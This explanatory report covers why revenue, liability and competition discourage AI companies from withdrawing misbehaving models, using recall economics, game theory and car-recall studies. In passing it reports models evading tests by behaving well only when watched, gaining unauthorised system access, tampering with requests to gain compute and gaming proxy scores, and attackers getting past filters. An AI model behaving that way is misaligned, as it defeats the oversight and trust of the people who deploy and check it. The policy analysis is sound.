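# Commercial and competitive incentives against withdrawing a profitable AI model

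## The choice after a deployed model is found to misbehave

AI companies sometimes learn after releasing a model that it behaves in unintended ways that can hurt people. A chatbot may encourage a user's delusions, or an AI agent (a model that can act on a computer as well as write) may delete files that nobody asked it to touch. The company must then decide whether to keep selling the model while it looks for a fix. Revenue and competition give it reasons to keep selling. Makers of cars, aircraft and drugs have faced comparable decisions for decades, but the question became pressing for AI only in the 2020s, when millions of people and businesses began to rely on a few companies' models every day.

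A *deployed model* is one that customers or the public already use. *Misbehaviour* is anything a model does that its developer did not intend and that can harm users or others, whatever the cause. Most of the models in question are large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and produce writing or software on request. People use them through an app such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Businesses often use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the model and use the answers. Such a business may have built its whole product on a model that another company can switch off.

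### From doing nothing to withdrawal

Doing nothing costs the company least in the short run. Users and bystanders bear the harm, and the company risks someone later finding out what it knew. A warning leaves users to avoid the fault themselves, and it helps only those who read it and can act on it.

A *patch* is a repair that leaves the underlying model in service. The developer might rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before the user's message), add a safety classifier (a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks some of them), or give the model a small amount of extra training. The developer pays for the engineering. Users put up with any remaining fault and with a filter blocking some harmless requests by mistake.

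A *rollback* replaces the model with an earlier version. Users lose any improvements made since, and the rollback helps only if the earlier version lacks the fault. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) notes that a developer unsure of this may have to pull earlier versions as well. *Retraining* repeats a large part of the model's training to remove the fault. The developer bears the expense and the delay, and still has to choose what users get in the meantime.

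*Withdrawal* ends or suspends access to the model. It stops the harm soonest, but the company loses sales and customers lose a tool that their own products may need. O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries a sudden shutdown could cause deaths.

Companies can also restrict a model without removing it. They can block particular users, cap how many requests anyone may send, switch off features such as web browsing, and forbid high-stakes uses (O'Brien and colleagues). The restricted customers bear most of the inconvenience, but the company loses money too. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Barring those customers promptly would have lost the company some of that revenue.

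Two invented scenarios in *Deployment corrections* show how a company might choose among these measures. In one, a developer raises the number of prompts that customers may send per hour, and political operatives use the extra capacity to run automated agents against a small country's government. The developer restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services, and lifts it some months later. In the other, attackers find ways past a model's filters faster than the developer can patch them, and the model gives out instructions for making airborne rabies. The developer considers keeping access open for approved customers but decides against it because the attackers could hijack their accounts. It withdraws the model until it has built and tested better defences. A partial measure is enough in the first scenario because the developer can identify and reverse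 the change that made the harm possible. In the second, only withdrawal would prevent further harm.

### Four pressures against withdrawal

A company that withdraws a model loses the revenue from it but still pays for computers and staff. Customers who lose access can take their work to a rival, and some will not come back. Withdrawing the model also amounts to admitting that it was faulty, which may attract lawsuits and regulators and cast doubt on the company's other products. The first evidence of a fault is usually incomplete, so managers can believe, sometimes correctly, that the problem is too rare or too mild to justify the loss.

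Doubt strengthens the other three pressures, because the company can estimate the sales it will lose next week, but the harm it would prevent is uncertain and falls largely on other people. O'Brien and colleagues note that a monitoring system with too low a threshold would lead a developer to withdraw models needlessly, harming users as well as itself, while too high a threshold could allow a catastrophe. A company that hesitates over weak evidence may therefore be acting sensibly, and an outsider who sees only the delay cannot easily tell whether it was.

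Profit sometimes favours withdrawing a faulty model. Businesses pay for models that follow instructions and get facts right, so a fault that customers notice can drive them away, just as an outage can. The pressures against withdrawal are strongest when customers do not notice the fault, when they enjoy it, or when it harms someone else.

### What a week offline could cost

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell the best-known models. OpenAI told investors that its revenue rose by nearly half to $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) gives Anthropic's revenue for the same quarter. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) gives cloud sales for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet does not disclose revenue for its Gemini app,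 according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). Rijo also cites usage estimates from the measurement firm Comscore, which did not publish margins of error. Willison (2026) cites the Financial Times for the number of large customers Anthropic has.

| Company | Revenue, July to September 2026 | Average per week | Users and customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $10 billion | about $0.8 billion | ChatGPT took half of US prompts across seven assistants in June 2026 |
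| Anthropic | $16.8 billion | about $1.3 billion | 6,000 customers spending at least $100,000 a year each |
| Google | $30.7 billion (whole cloud division) | about $2.4 billion | More than 1 billion monthly users of the Gemini app; 30% of the same US prompts |

Press reports more often quote annualised revenue, which projects a recent pace of sales over twelve months. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) put OpenAI's at about $50 billion, unchanged in two months. The measure also depends on accounting choices. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, reports that OpenAI's figure fell from about $70 billion partly because of a change in accounting treatment. Quarterly revenue is therefore a safer basis for estimating a week's revenue.

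Even so, the weekly averages are the upper end of the loss, because a company rarely has to withdraw everything at once and customers can often move to another of its models. Billing data from companies that use Ramp's payment cards, which Willison reproduces, show that Claude Opus 4.8 took 28% of those companies' spending on Anthropic's models in July 2026, and no other single model took more than 8.3%. If that share held across all of Anthropic's customers, a week without its best-selling model would have cost Anthropic at most about $360 million at third-quarter rates. Google's figure overstates the potential loss further because its cloud division also rents out computers and storage.

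Whether a company can afford such a loss depends on whether one looks at its profit or its cash. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had an adjusted operating margin of 11% in the third quarter, or roughly $1.8 billion in adjusted profit. A full week without sales, with costs unchanged, would have wiped out about 70% of that profit. But Anthropic also held $131 billion in cash, so a week offline would not have threatened its survival. OpenAI has less room to absorb a loss. Its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections, according to EconoTimes, and the Wall Street Journal judged that it "remains far off from profitability" (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*).

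Losing customers permanently would cost far more than losing a week's sales. Nolan reports that Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about 5% each on average. At that average, losing one of them permanently would cost as much over twenty weeks as a complete shutdown would in one. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all compete with it, so a customer who loses Claude there already has an account with a competitor. These figures don't show how many customers would switch, which data on switching would help estimate. OpenAI also relies on business customers, which provided more than half of its third-quarter revenue, according to Blake.

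### The argument as applied to AI

In September 2023, O'Brien, Ee and Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy argued that developers need a rehearsed way to restrict or remove a model already in use, because tests before release will miss some dangers. Users find new ways to employ a model, outside programmers connect it to tools that extend its abilities, and a sufficiently deceptive model might behave well only when it detects that it is being tested. They borrowed their procedure from cybersecurity, where firms prepare for an intrusion, watch for it, contain it and review what went wrong.

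A company might not withdraw a misbehaving model because doing so harms the company itself. Withdrawal breaks customers' applications, which damages the developer's reputation. The company also loses income during the outage and perhaps customers after it, and it may face legal claims if its contracts did not reserve the right to suspend service. Competition also discourages withdrawal, because a cautious firm loses customers to less careful competitors. Openly released models, which anyone can download and run, may soon match the withdrawn one, in which case withdrawing it does little for safety. Competition also tempts developers to play down risks before release, which leaves more faults to correct afterwards.

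O'Brien and colleagues proposed remedies for most of these disincentives. A developer can offer customers an older model as a fallback, pay refunds, and write the right to suspend service into its contracts. Companies could also pool the risk in a mutual insurance club, as shipowners do, so that the others cover part of the loss when one has to withdraw a model. O'Brien and colleagues had no settled answer for the hardest case, in which one company withdraws its model while its rivals carry on, and they listed the incentive problem among their questions for future research.

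O'Brien and colleagues expected companies to become less willing to withdraw AI models as other products came to depend on them. They based this on reasoning and analogy, and the real examples they cited were of companies withdrawing models quickly. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic messages, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a language model for science, after three days because it made things up. They noted that neither model had been available long enough for other products to depend on it. They also reported evidence on both sides of whether competition was already making companies careless, including public accounts of developers delaying releases to run safety tests.

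The same group restated the proposal in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), adding that developers should set thresholds for action in advance and log a model's use continuously. The dependence they worried about has since grown. By Nolan's account, Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Mowshowitz reads the documents for the company's stock market listing as showing that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. Companies do sometimes disclose faults, however. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors in the same documents that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests.

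### How an AI service differs from a car or a drug

Most of what researchers know about delayed withdrawals concerns physical products, and an AI service differs from these in ways that both help and hinder withdrawal. A carmaker has to trace the owners of a faulty car and persuade them to bring it to a dealer. The developer of a hosted model runs it on computers that it owns or rents, so one change can reach every user within hours. The company therefore can't use slow repairs as an excuse, but it also has more reason to choose a partial repair, because it can improve on it the following week. O'Brien and colleagues note that this control is limited, because a developer cannot recall a model that it has released for download, and a partner company that holds its own copy must agree to act.

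A car buyer has already paid when the recall notice arrives, so the maker loses the cost of the repair and perhaps some future sales. Users of an AI service pay by subscription or by usage, so suspending it puts the company's current income at risk, and customers who pay by usage stop paying at once. A suspension is easy to reverse, though, whereas a drugmaker must restock pharmacies after a recall.

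Faults in AI models are also often matters of degree. An airbag that sprays metal is defective by any standard, but every chatbot flatters its users a little and every model makes some false statements. Someone has to decide what rate is intolerable, and it is hard to choose a good measure. *Deployment corrections* describes a third scenario, in which a model tampers with other users' requests to gain computing power, and the service shuts down automatically once users mark 3% of answers as unsatisfactory. But people see only about a tenth of the corrupted answers, because other software consumes the rest, so the shutdown would happen only when about 30% of all answers were already wrong. When a fault is a matter of degree, a company that wants to delay acting can nearly always find a measure that makes the problem look small.

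### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence help show how much these pressures matter. Economists use models to work out when a profit-seeking firm would recall a product and when it would wait. These models can isolate a mechanism but cannot show how often it operates. Researchers have also used statistics to study how real firms behave and experiments to test what influences decision-makers, mostly for physical goods overseen by experienced regulators. Histories of delays at carmakers, Boeing and drug companies draw on internal documents that show what managers knew and when, but investigators tend to pick cases that ended badly.

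Data on how readily people switch AI assistants can be used to test whether rivals pose a real threat, and estimates of what each repair would cost show how worthwhile the alternatives to withdrawal are. The conduct of AI companies is the most direct evidence but also the most limited. It comes from a few episodes, including the forced suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and OpenAI's handling of excessive flattery in GPT-4o, and the companies are often the main sources. Cases in which a company held a model back are as important as cases of delay because they show the conditions under which a company accepts the loss.

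## Economic models of when a firm recalls a product

A firm that cares only about profit withdraws a product when the harm it expects to pay for exceeds what withdrawal would cost it. In symbols, the firm withdraws if

*s* × *p* × *h* × *T* > *m* × *T* + *c* + *a*

On the left, *p* is the chance that the fault is real, *h* is the harm it does each week if it is real, *T* is the number of weeks the repair takes, and *s* is the share of the harm that the firm pays for. On the right, *m* is the weekly margin (revenue minus the cost of serving customers), *c* is the future profit lost when customers leave for good, and *a* is the cost of admitting the fault.

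### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a firm learns that its AI model may have a fault that would take four weeks to repair. The model earns a margin of $50 million a week, so taking it offline for four weeks would cost $200 million. The firm would also permanently lose 2% of its 10 million customers, each worth $300 in future profit, for a further loss of $60 million. Admitting the fault would cost another $100 million, bringing the total cost of withdrawal to $360 million. The firm thinks there is a 50% chance that the fault is real, in which case it does $200 million of harm a week. The expected harm from four more weeks on sale is therefore $400 million, but the firm expects to pay for only a quarter of it, or $100 million. Because this is less than the cost of withdrawal, the firm keeps selling.

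Society as a whole, unlike the firm, would gain from withdrawal if rivals served users equally well. Withdrawal would prevent all $400 million of expected harm. The $60 million of future profit from departing customers would go to rivals rather than be lost, and most of the $100 million would likewise go to claimants or competitors. Leaving legal fees aside, society would lose at most the $200 million of margin, and less if users spent the four weeks with a rival. But if nothing could replace the model, users would lose too, and keeping it on sale would be better overall once their loss exceeded $200 million.

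A firm may avoid paying for most of the harm its product causes because some victims never connect their injury with the product and others cannot prove the connection. US law also does little to punish a late recall. Bexis (2024), writing on the Drug and Device Law blog, notes that the common law does not require manufacturers to recall a product unless the government orders it. A victim whose only complaint is that a recall came late therefore has no claim.

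The table below varies the figures in the example.

| Change to the example | Cost the firm avoids by withdrawing | Cost of withdrawing | Firm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $360 million | Keeps selling |
| The firm is certain that the fault is real | $200 million | $360 million | Keeps selling |
| Margin is $20 million a week | $100 million | $240 million | Keeps selling |
| No customers leave for good | $100 million | $300 million | Keeps selling |
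| Admitting the fault costs nothing | $100 million | $260 million | Keeps selling |
| A real fault would itself drive away a fifth of customers | $400 million | $360 million | Withdraws |
| The firm pays for all the harm | $400 million | $360 million | Withdraws |
| The firm pays for all the harm, but withdrawal loses it 4% of customers | $400 million | $420 million | Keeps selling |
| The firm pays for all the harm, but the repair takes three weeks | $300 million | $310 million | Keeps selling |

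Easing any one of the four pressures does not change the firm's choice. Even if it is certain that the fault is real, it keeps selling. The firm withdraws only if it pays for more than 90% of the harm, or if customers dislike the fault enough to leave because of it. Strong competition can cancel out even full payment, since a firm that pays for all the harm still keeps selling if withdrawal drives away 4% of customers instead of 2%. Measured switching rates are therefore important for judging how real AI companies would behave. A firm with a quick fix has more reason to apply it without taking the model offline, because a short outage loses as many customers as a long one and the cost of admitting the fault is the same.

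Doubt about whether a fault is real can justify some delay even from society's point of view. Suppose that a one-week test would settle the question, and that engineers start the repair immediately in either case. Withdrawing at once costs society $200 million. Selling for one more week causes $100 million of expected harm, and the 50% chance of then having to withdraw for the remaining three weeks adds an average of $75 million. Waiting for the test therefore costs $175 million, $25 million less than withdrawing at once. If the test took two weeks, waiting would cost $250 million and immediate withdrawal would be better. But the firm in the example would keep selling whatever the test showed, so it has no reason to pay for the test.

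### Why firms that delay also investigate less

The inequality leaves out a firm's choices about when to act and how hard to look for the fault. Mao, Dong and Lee (2022) modelled both choices in *Before It's Too Late*. They assumed that sales follow a Bass diffusion curve, starting slowly, speeding up as buyers hear about the product from one another, and finally tailing off. In their model, a firm notices a possible defect and investigates it, and more effort shortens the investigation. Once the firm has identified a serious defect, it chooses a recall date.

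Delaying a recall protects sales, because publicity about a recall puts off future buyers and shortens the product's life. But the firm must repair every unit it sells in the meantime, compensate the owners, and possibly pay a penalty that grows with the delay. Mao and colleagues found that a firm will consider delaying when its margin is high compared with the cost of recalling each unit, when publicity would hurt sales badly, and when it notices the defect early in the product's life. Early on, few units sell each week, so waiting adds little to the repair bill, while most of the sales that bad publicity could damage are still to come.

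A firm that plans to delay a recall has little reason to investigate. A firm that would recall promptly wants to identify a serious defect quickly, because each additional week of sales raises its costs. A firm that would wait anyway gains nothing from learning this sooner, and the penalty for delay starts to grow once it knows. Investigation helps such a firm only if the defect turns out to be minor, so it makes less effort the more likely the defect is to be serious, and none if it is certain. An outsider who judged the danger by how urgently such a firm investigated would therefore see less danger when a serious defect was more likely.

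A firm that notices a defect soon after launch can end up recalling the product later, even if it acts as soon as it knows the cause, because it has less experience of the defect and may need longer to investigate. According to an earlier abstract of *Before It's Too Late* (2021), whether this happens depends on how quickly the firm learns about the defect and on the penalty for delay. Penalties can also backfire if a regulator counts delay only from the day the firm identified the defect, because the firm can claim that it was still investigating. Mao and colleagues therefore considered a separate fine for firms caught prolonging an investigation or hiding evidence.

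Tests on data from the car industry found evidence supporting the economic model's implications. Unlike with cars, another week of selling a hosted AI model adds nothing to the cost of repair. In the economic model, only compensation, penalties and the risk of exposure would then discourage delay. But a company that can repair its AI model without interrupting sales has less to gain from waiting.

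### When a recall brings lawsuits

*How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products* (Ben-Shahar, 2005) sets out a preliminary model in which admitting a fault can cost a manufacturer more than the harm it prevents. The manufacturer has already sold a product when it learns privately that the product may be dangerous. It can recall the product, keep selling, or pay for research that would settle the question. The injury has other possible causes. For example, a drug may cause heart attacks, but many patients would have had one anyway. If the manufacturer keeps selling, only the users whom the product actually injured win compensation. Ben-Shahar assumes that a recall works as a confession, after which every injured user sues and wins.

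An invented example shows the effect. A company has sold a drug to 600,000 people and could sell it to another million at $100 each, which is also what the drug is worth to them. There is a 50% chance that the drug is dangerous. If it is, each user suffers an injury worth $1,000, and the drug is responsible for 40% of these injuries. Stopping sales would prevent an expected $200 million of harm and forgo only $100 million of value, so a recall is worthwhile. But the company compares its own costs:

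- If it keeps selling, it earns $100 million and expects to pay $320 million to victims among all 1.6 million users, a net loss of $220 million.
- If it recalls the drug, it earns nothing and expects to pay $300 million, because all 600,000 earlier users can now claim, including those whom the drug did not injure.

The company is $80 million better off if it keeps selling. It would keep selling even if it were certain that the drug was dangerous, because it would then lose $540 million by selling and $600 million by recalling. The company has no financial reason to pay for research that would prove the danger, because the result would not change its decision.

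The problem grows with the number of past users. Ben-Shahar shows that the company recalls only if the value of the product is less than *q* × *H* × [*π* − *α*(1 − *π*)], where *q* is the chance of danger, *H* is the injury per user, *π* is the share of victims who would win without a recall, and *α* is past sales divided by the sales still at stake. The socially best rule leaves out *α*(1 − *π*). If that term is larger than *π*, the company never recalls the product, however severe the injury.

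This result is discouraging for AI. Suppose a chatbot has had steady use for six months and a repair would take it offline for four weeks. Its past use is then 6.5 times the use that the repair would interrupt, and the developer would withdraw it only if at least about 87% of the victims could win their cases without the admission. Few victims could do so if the harm was a mental health crisis, because such crises usually have several possible causes.

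Ben-Shahar concludes that heavier liability would only make companies slower to recall and less willing to do research, but the algebra supports a narrower claim, that liability lengthens delay if it rises only after a recall. If courts multiplied damages by the same factor with or without a recall, the drug company in the example would recall once the multiple passed five. Had the company sold to 700,000 people instead of 600,000, no multiple would lead it to recall, because the bracketed term in the formula would be negative. Whether tougher courts help therefore depends on how many people have already used the product and how easily they can prove their cases.

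Ben-Shahar proposes preventing a recall from adding to the claims against the company. Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence already bars plaintiffs from using later safety measures to prove that a product was defective. If the rule worked perfectly, the same share of victims would win with or without a recall, and the company would make the right choice. But a recall still alerts people who had not suspected the product, so the rule can remove only part of the disincentive.

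The assumption that everyone sues and wins after a recall is extreme, but Ben-Shahar gives evidence that recalls can greatly increase lawsuits. Nobody had sued Bayer over its cholesterol drug Baycol before the company recalled it, and nearly 15,000 lawsuits followed within a year. The model also leaves out rivals, since it sets the product's price equal to its value to customers. The revenue a manufacturer gives up in a recall therefore matches the value its customers lose, so a manufacturer with full information that has to pay for all the harm makes the right decision even though it wants to protect its revenue. That argument fails when customers could get the same service from a competitor.

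Other economists reach more favourable conclusions about liability. Chen and Hua (2010), in *Ex ante Investment, Ex post Remedy, and Product Liability*, found that greater liability gives a firm more reason to recall a product or otherwise fix it after sale. In their model, a firm that expects to correct faults later may invest less in quality beforehand. But liability also makes customers more willing to buy, and higher sales increase the return on investing in quality.

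### Buybacks, warnings and ignored recalls

A recall of a physical product also needs the owners' cooperation. In 2000 the retailer Williams-Sonoma learned that a gas grill it had sold might not switch off. It contacted nearly 1,000 buyers and offered each a full refund of $200 and a $50 gift certificate, and all but two returned the grill. Spier (2011), in *Product Safety, Buybacks and the Post-Sale Duty to Warn*, contrasts this with the BernzOMatic Company, which offered $250 for the return of heaters that had sold for $35, but about 7,000 of the 40,000 heaters remained in homes.

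Spier modelled a manufacturer that must pay for all injuries its product causes and can buy the product back to prevent them. Customers value the product differently, and they return it only if the refund exceeds that value. A higher refund brings in more returns, but the manufacturer also pays more to everyone who would have accepted less, so it offers less than the harm it expects each unit to cause. In a simplified version with invented figures, a million customers place values on the product that are spread evenly from $0 to $100, and each unit will cause its owner $80 of harm. The manufacturer's best refund is $40, which 400,000 customers accept, although 800,000 would be better off returning the product if they bore the harm themselves. The manufacturer saves $16 million before the cost of organising the recall, while society could gain as much as $32 million. If the recall cost $20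 million to organise, the manufacturer would not carry it out, even though it would be worthwhile for society.

A duty to warn could correct this. Under the rule Spier analyses, a manufacturer pays for injuries only if it failed to give a warning that the risk justified. Warned customers then bear the remaining risk and decide sensibly whether to keep using the product. More than 30 US states have adopted some version of the duty. To apply it accurately, though, a court would need to know the size of the risk, how much customers valued the product and what a warning would have cost. Spier also finds that the prospect of later warnings reduces spending on safe design, because customers who expect a warning will not pay as much extra for a safer product. This finding assumes that buyers can observe the company's spending on safety, which AI customers can rarely do.

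Hua (2011), in *Product Recall and Liability*, asked who should be liable for harm to customers who ignore a recall. If the manufacturer remains fully liable to them, a recall reduces its liability less, so the manufacturer may recall too rarely or pay too little towards the cost of returning the product. If the recall ends its liability, more customers return the product, and the extra cost may discourage a recall. Which rule leads to more recalls depends on the circumstances. Users could ignore the recall of an AI model they have downloaded, but they can hardly ignore the withdrawal of a hosted one.

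Spier describes an earlier model by Welling in which long-lived firms build a reputation for disclosing defects, which raises their later sales. This would make the cost of admission in the inequality smaller, or even negative. In the AI example, however, even if the admission earned the firm $100 million in future trust, withdrawal would still cost $160 million, more than the $100 million of harm it would avoid.

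### Two firms with the same fault

Rivals affect how many customers a firm loses, and their decisions can also change the firm's best choice. Suppose that two AI companies find the same fault in their models. Each has the figures in the first example, except that it now expects to pay for 80% of the harm its model does. Suppose also that if one company withdraws its model, the fault becomes public, and courts make a company that keeps selling pay for all the harm. The table gives the cost to either company.

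| | Rival keeps selling | Rival withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps selling | $320 million | $340 million |
| Company withdraws | $360 million | $300 million |

If both companies keep selling, each pays $320 million, which is 80% of the $400 million of harm. A company that withdraws alone pays the $360 million from the first example. A company that sells alone pays for all $400 million of harm but gains customers worth $60 million from its rival. If both withdraw, customers cannot switch to the other company, so each loses only its margin and the cost of the admission.

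Each company would withdraw if the other did, and both prefer that outcome to both selling, but neither wants to go first. Game theorists call this a coordination problem. If the companies decide at the same time, each withdraws only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so. An insurance club of the kind O'Brien and colleagues proposed would remove the problem if it covered more than $40 million of a lone company's loss. A regulator could also remove it by ordering both companies to stop. A coordination problem would make recalls by rival firms come in clusters, which researchers can check statistically.

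The good outcome, in which both companies withdraw, is fragile. A company that sells alone could also earn money from its rival's stranded users during the four weeks. If it earned more than $40 million of the $200 million that the rival gives up, it would keep selling. The two would then be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by selling, whatever the other does. A promise from the rival would not help, but a binding agreement or a regulator would. Coordination also fails if the companies pay for little of the harm. If each pays for a quarter, both selling costs each company $100 million and both withdrawing costs each $300 million, so they would agree to keep selling. A joint withdrawal is also harder to justify to society, because users lose the service entirely.

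### Rushing a launch to beat a rival

Competition also affects how many faults reach customers. Kim, Koenigsberg and Ofek (2022), in *I Don’t “Recall”*, modelled firms about to launch new products. Each can run quality tests, which take time but ensure the product has no defects, or launch at once and risk a recall. Launching first captures early customers, but a recall costs money and damages the firm's reputation when it later tries to sell the product.

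Kim and colleagues found that competition can lead both firms to skip the tests, although both would earn more if they had committed to testing. When a rival might go bankrupt, harsher consequences for a recall can make firms more willing to rush, presumably because a recall is then more likely to eliminate the rival and leave the survivor with its customers. Firms are most tempted to skip testing when customers' tastes differ moderately.

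The model concerns the decision to launch, so it does not show whether a firm would later withdraw a product it had rushed out. It also assumes that testing finds every defect, which is more realistic for a household appliance than for an AI model, whose developers expect some dangers to appear only in use. Even an AI company that took the time to test would therefore sometimes have to decide whether to withdraw a product.

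### Market prices and misaligned AI agents

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, examines whether market prices might restrain a misbehaving AI even when no company withdraws it. It models how far AI agents already at work will divert computing capacity from the tasks their owners intended. It does not model recalls, since no firm in the paper discovers a fault and decides whether to stop selling.

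Each agent in the model values its firm's profit but also a "proxy score", which it can raise, for example, by passing a performance test without doing the work the test was meant to measure. It divides a fixed amount of computing capacity between useful work and raising the score. If agents across the economy divert more capacity to the score, useful AI work becomes scarce. Firms then want fewer workers at the current wage, and because the number of workers is fixed, wages fall. Cheaper labour makes each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable, so an agent that values profit has a reason to shift capacity back to it. Pinter calls this price discipline. It has no effect on an agent that values only the score.

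Shared risk weakens this restraint. Pinter assumes that the more capacity agents divert in total, the more likely it is that a common loss will destroy part of the economy's output. The loss reduces firms' profits but not the agents' scores. As the loss becomes more likely, useful work becomes less rewarding relative to raising the score, so agents divert still more. This feedback would disappear if the loss reduced profits and scores in the same proportion.

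When the feedback is strong enough, the same economy can settle into very different states. In one of Pinter's illustrations, agents might divert about 3%, 35% or 87% of capacity. The middle state is unstable, so a small change in expectations would move the economy away from it. By Pinter's formula, the chance of the common loss is about 14% in the low state and 99% in the high one. But the illustration assumes the loss would destroy 99% of output. If it destroyed half and the other figures stayed the same, Pinter's condition would guarantee a single outcome. Pinter also asked leading AI models for plausible figures, and their central estimates imply one outcome with little diversion. The estimates are guesses about AI models, and Pinter treats the exercise as exploratory.

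The owners in this model ignore part of the harm for the same reason as the firm that pays for a quarter of it. Each owner takes the risk of a common loss as given when deciding how much AI capacity to install, although everyone's decisions together determine it. With a single industry, Pinter finds that a small coordinated cut in capacity makes people better off, provided the feedback is not too strong. With two industries the result can reverse, because expanding AI in one can make the other's output scarcer and more valuable, which draws the other industry's agents back to useful work. If every firm checks its agents more closely, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which partly undoes the benefit of checking. A small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to checking can still reduce both diversion and the risk of a common loss.

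## Statistical studies and experiments on recall decisions

The economic models imply that a firm will delay a recall when announcing it costs more than keeping quiet, and that rival firms may wait for one another to go first. Researchers have looked for this behaviour mostly among carmakers in the United States, where the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees recalls. They usually measure a recall's cost by the *abnormal return* around the announcement, the part of a share price change that general market movements do not explain.

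An abnormal return on the day a recall is announced reflects only what investors did not expect. Suppose a recall will cost shareholders $500 million. If investors already think it 60% likely, they have taken $300 million off the company's value, and the shares lose only the other $200 million on the announcement. If they had thought it 10% likely, the shares would lose $450 million. The total cost is the same, but a researcher who looked only at announcement days would conclude that the recall cost less than half as much in the first case as in the second. This bias affects several of the results below.

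### How far share prices fall

In 1985 the economists Jarrell and Peltzman found that car and drug recalls cost shareholders far more than the expense of repairing or replacing the products. Carmakers' shares fell by an average of 0.81% from the day before a recall announcement to the day after. Jarrell and Peltzman concluded that such losses were enough to deter companies from making dangerous products.

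Bromiley and Marcus (1989), in *The Deterrent to Dubious Corporate Behavior*, disputed this. They collected car recalls that the Wall Street Journal had reported in four two-year periods between 1967 and 1983 and kept the 147 that were large for the manufacturer. They then dropped any recall that the newspaper had hinted at in the previous year, which left 91. Shares fell 0.64% over the day before the announcement and the day itself, close to the earlier estimate. About a week later, they rose 1.11% over two days, more than making up the loss. Bromiley and Marcus acknowledged that the rebound might be due to chance.

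The change in share price also varied widely between recalls. The fall was statistically significant only in 1977–78, when NHTSA enforced the law most vigorously. Even then it was clear only for Chrysler, which was at risk of bankruptcy, and Ford, which faced a scandal over the Pinto's fuel tank. Share prices rose around the time of about 40% of the recalls. On 64% of the announcement days the newspaper also carried other news about the same company, so a manager could hardly have worked out the recall's effect from the share price.

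Bromiley and Marcus then estimated whether it would be profitable to sell a car like the Pinto without correcting its fault. A company that sold 1.5 million of them would save $11 to $23 a car and earn more by launching months earlier. After paying the victims who sued, it would be $5.3 million to $21 million better off, in 1981 dollars, if it were not forced to recall the cars. The table gives the chance of a recall above which selling the faulty car would be unprofitable.

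| What managers expect a recall to cost | If the gain is $5.3 million | If the gain is $21 million |
|---|---|---|
| Notices, repairs and lost sales ($34 million with the lower gain, $151 million with the higher) | 16% | 14% |
| The average two-day share price fall ($27 million) | 20% | 79% |
| The average two-day fall in 1977–78 ($61 million) | 9% | 34% |
| The average fall over 21 days, including the rebound ($8 million) | 63% | Profitable even if a recall is certain |

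The real chance was probably low. Only 7 of the 29 recalls that NHTSA requested between 1981 and 1987 took place even in part, and many faults never led to a request. But the share price rows probably understate the deterrent, because they apply the average fall after a large recall, which for Ford meant more than 20,000 cars, to a recall of 1.5 million.

Both sides of this debate asked whether falling share prices discourage firms from making faulty products. But once a faulty product is on sale, the prospect of a fall also discourages the firm from announcing a recall. Because the loss comes with the announcement, a larger loss means the firm gains more by waiting, unless it expects the fault to come out anyway. Larger share price losses could therefore lead to both safer cars and slower recalls.

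More recent estimates of the loss are larger. Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2013), in *Product Recalls, Resource Reallocation, and Contagion along the Supply Chain*, studied 816 US recalls of cars, food, drugs, medical devices and consumer goods from 2006 to 2010. The recalling firms' shares fell by an average of 1.72% over eleven trading days, or about $286 million per firm. Their sales fell relative to those of similar firms over the next one and two years, and they spent more on advertising, apparently to repair their brands.

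An average is an unreliable guide to any particular recall, though. Astvansh, Antia and Tellis reviewed the marketing research in *Product Recall* and found reported reactions ranging from a rise of about 6% to a fall of more than 17%. Nobody had combined the results statistically, and nearly all the evidence concerned American cars, food and consumer goods.

### Waiting for a rival to go first

If the first firm to recall loses the most, recalls by different firms should cluster together. *Hiding in the Herd*, by Mukherjee, Wowak and colleagues, tested this on 3,117 US car recalls from 1966 to 2013. It used a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event temporarily raises the chance of another, to separate the recalls that opened a cluster from those that followed.

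They found that 73% of recalls occurred in clusters. On average, a cluster began after 16 days without a recall, lasted 34 days and included 7.6 recalls after the first, or 8.6 in all. Carmakers announced a recall every five or six days on average over the whole period, so 34 days would have contained about six recalls even if the companies had ignored one another. The comparison is rough because recalls were more frequent in some years than in others.

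Companies have a motive to bunch recalls because of how their share prices respond. The share price penalty for the firm that opened a cluster was up to 67% larger than for those that followed, so if a follower's shares fell by 0.6%, the leader's might fall by 1%. The leader's penalty grew with the time since the last cluster, and a follower's advantage shrank the longer it waited. After a long period without a cluster, carmakers therefore have more reason to let another go first, and to follow quickly once one does.

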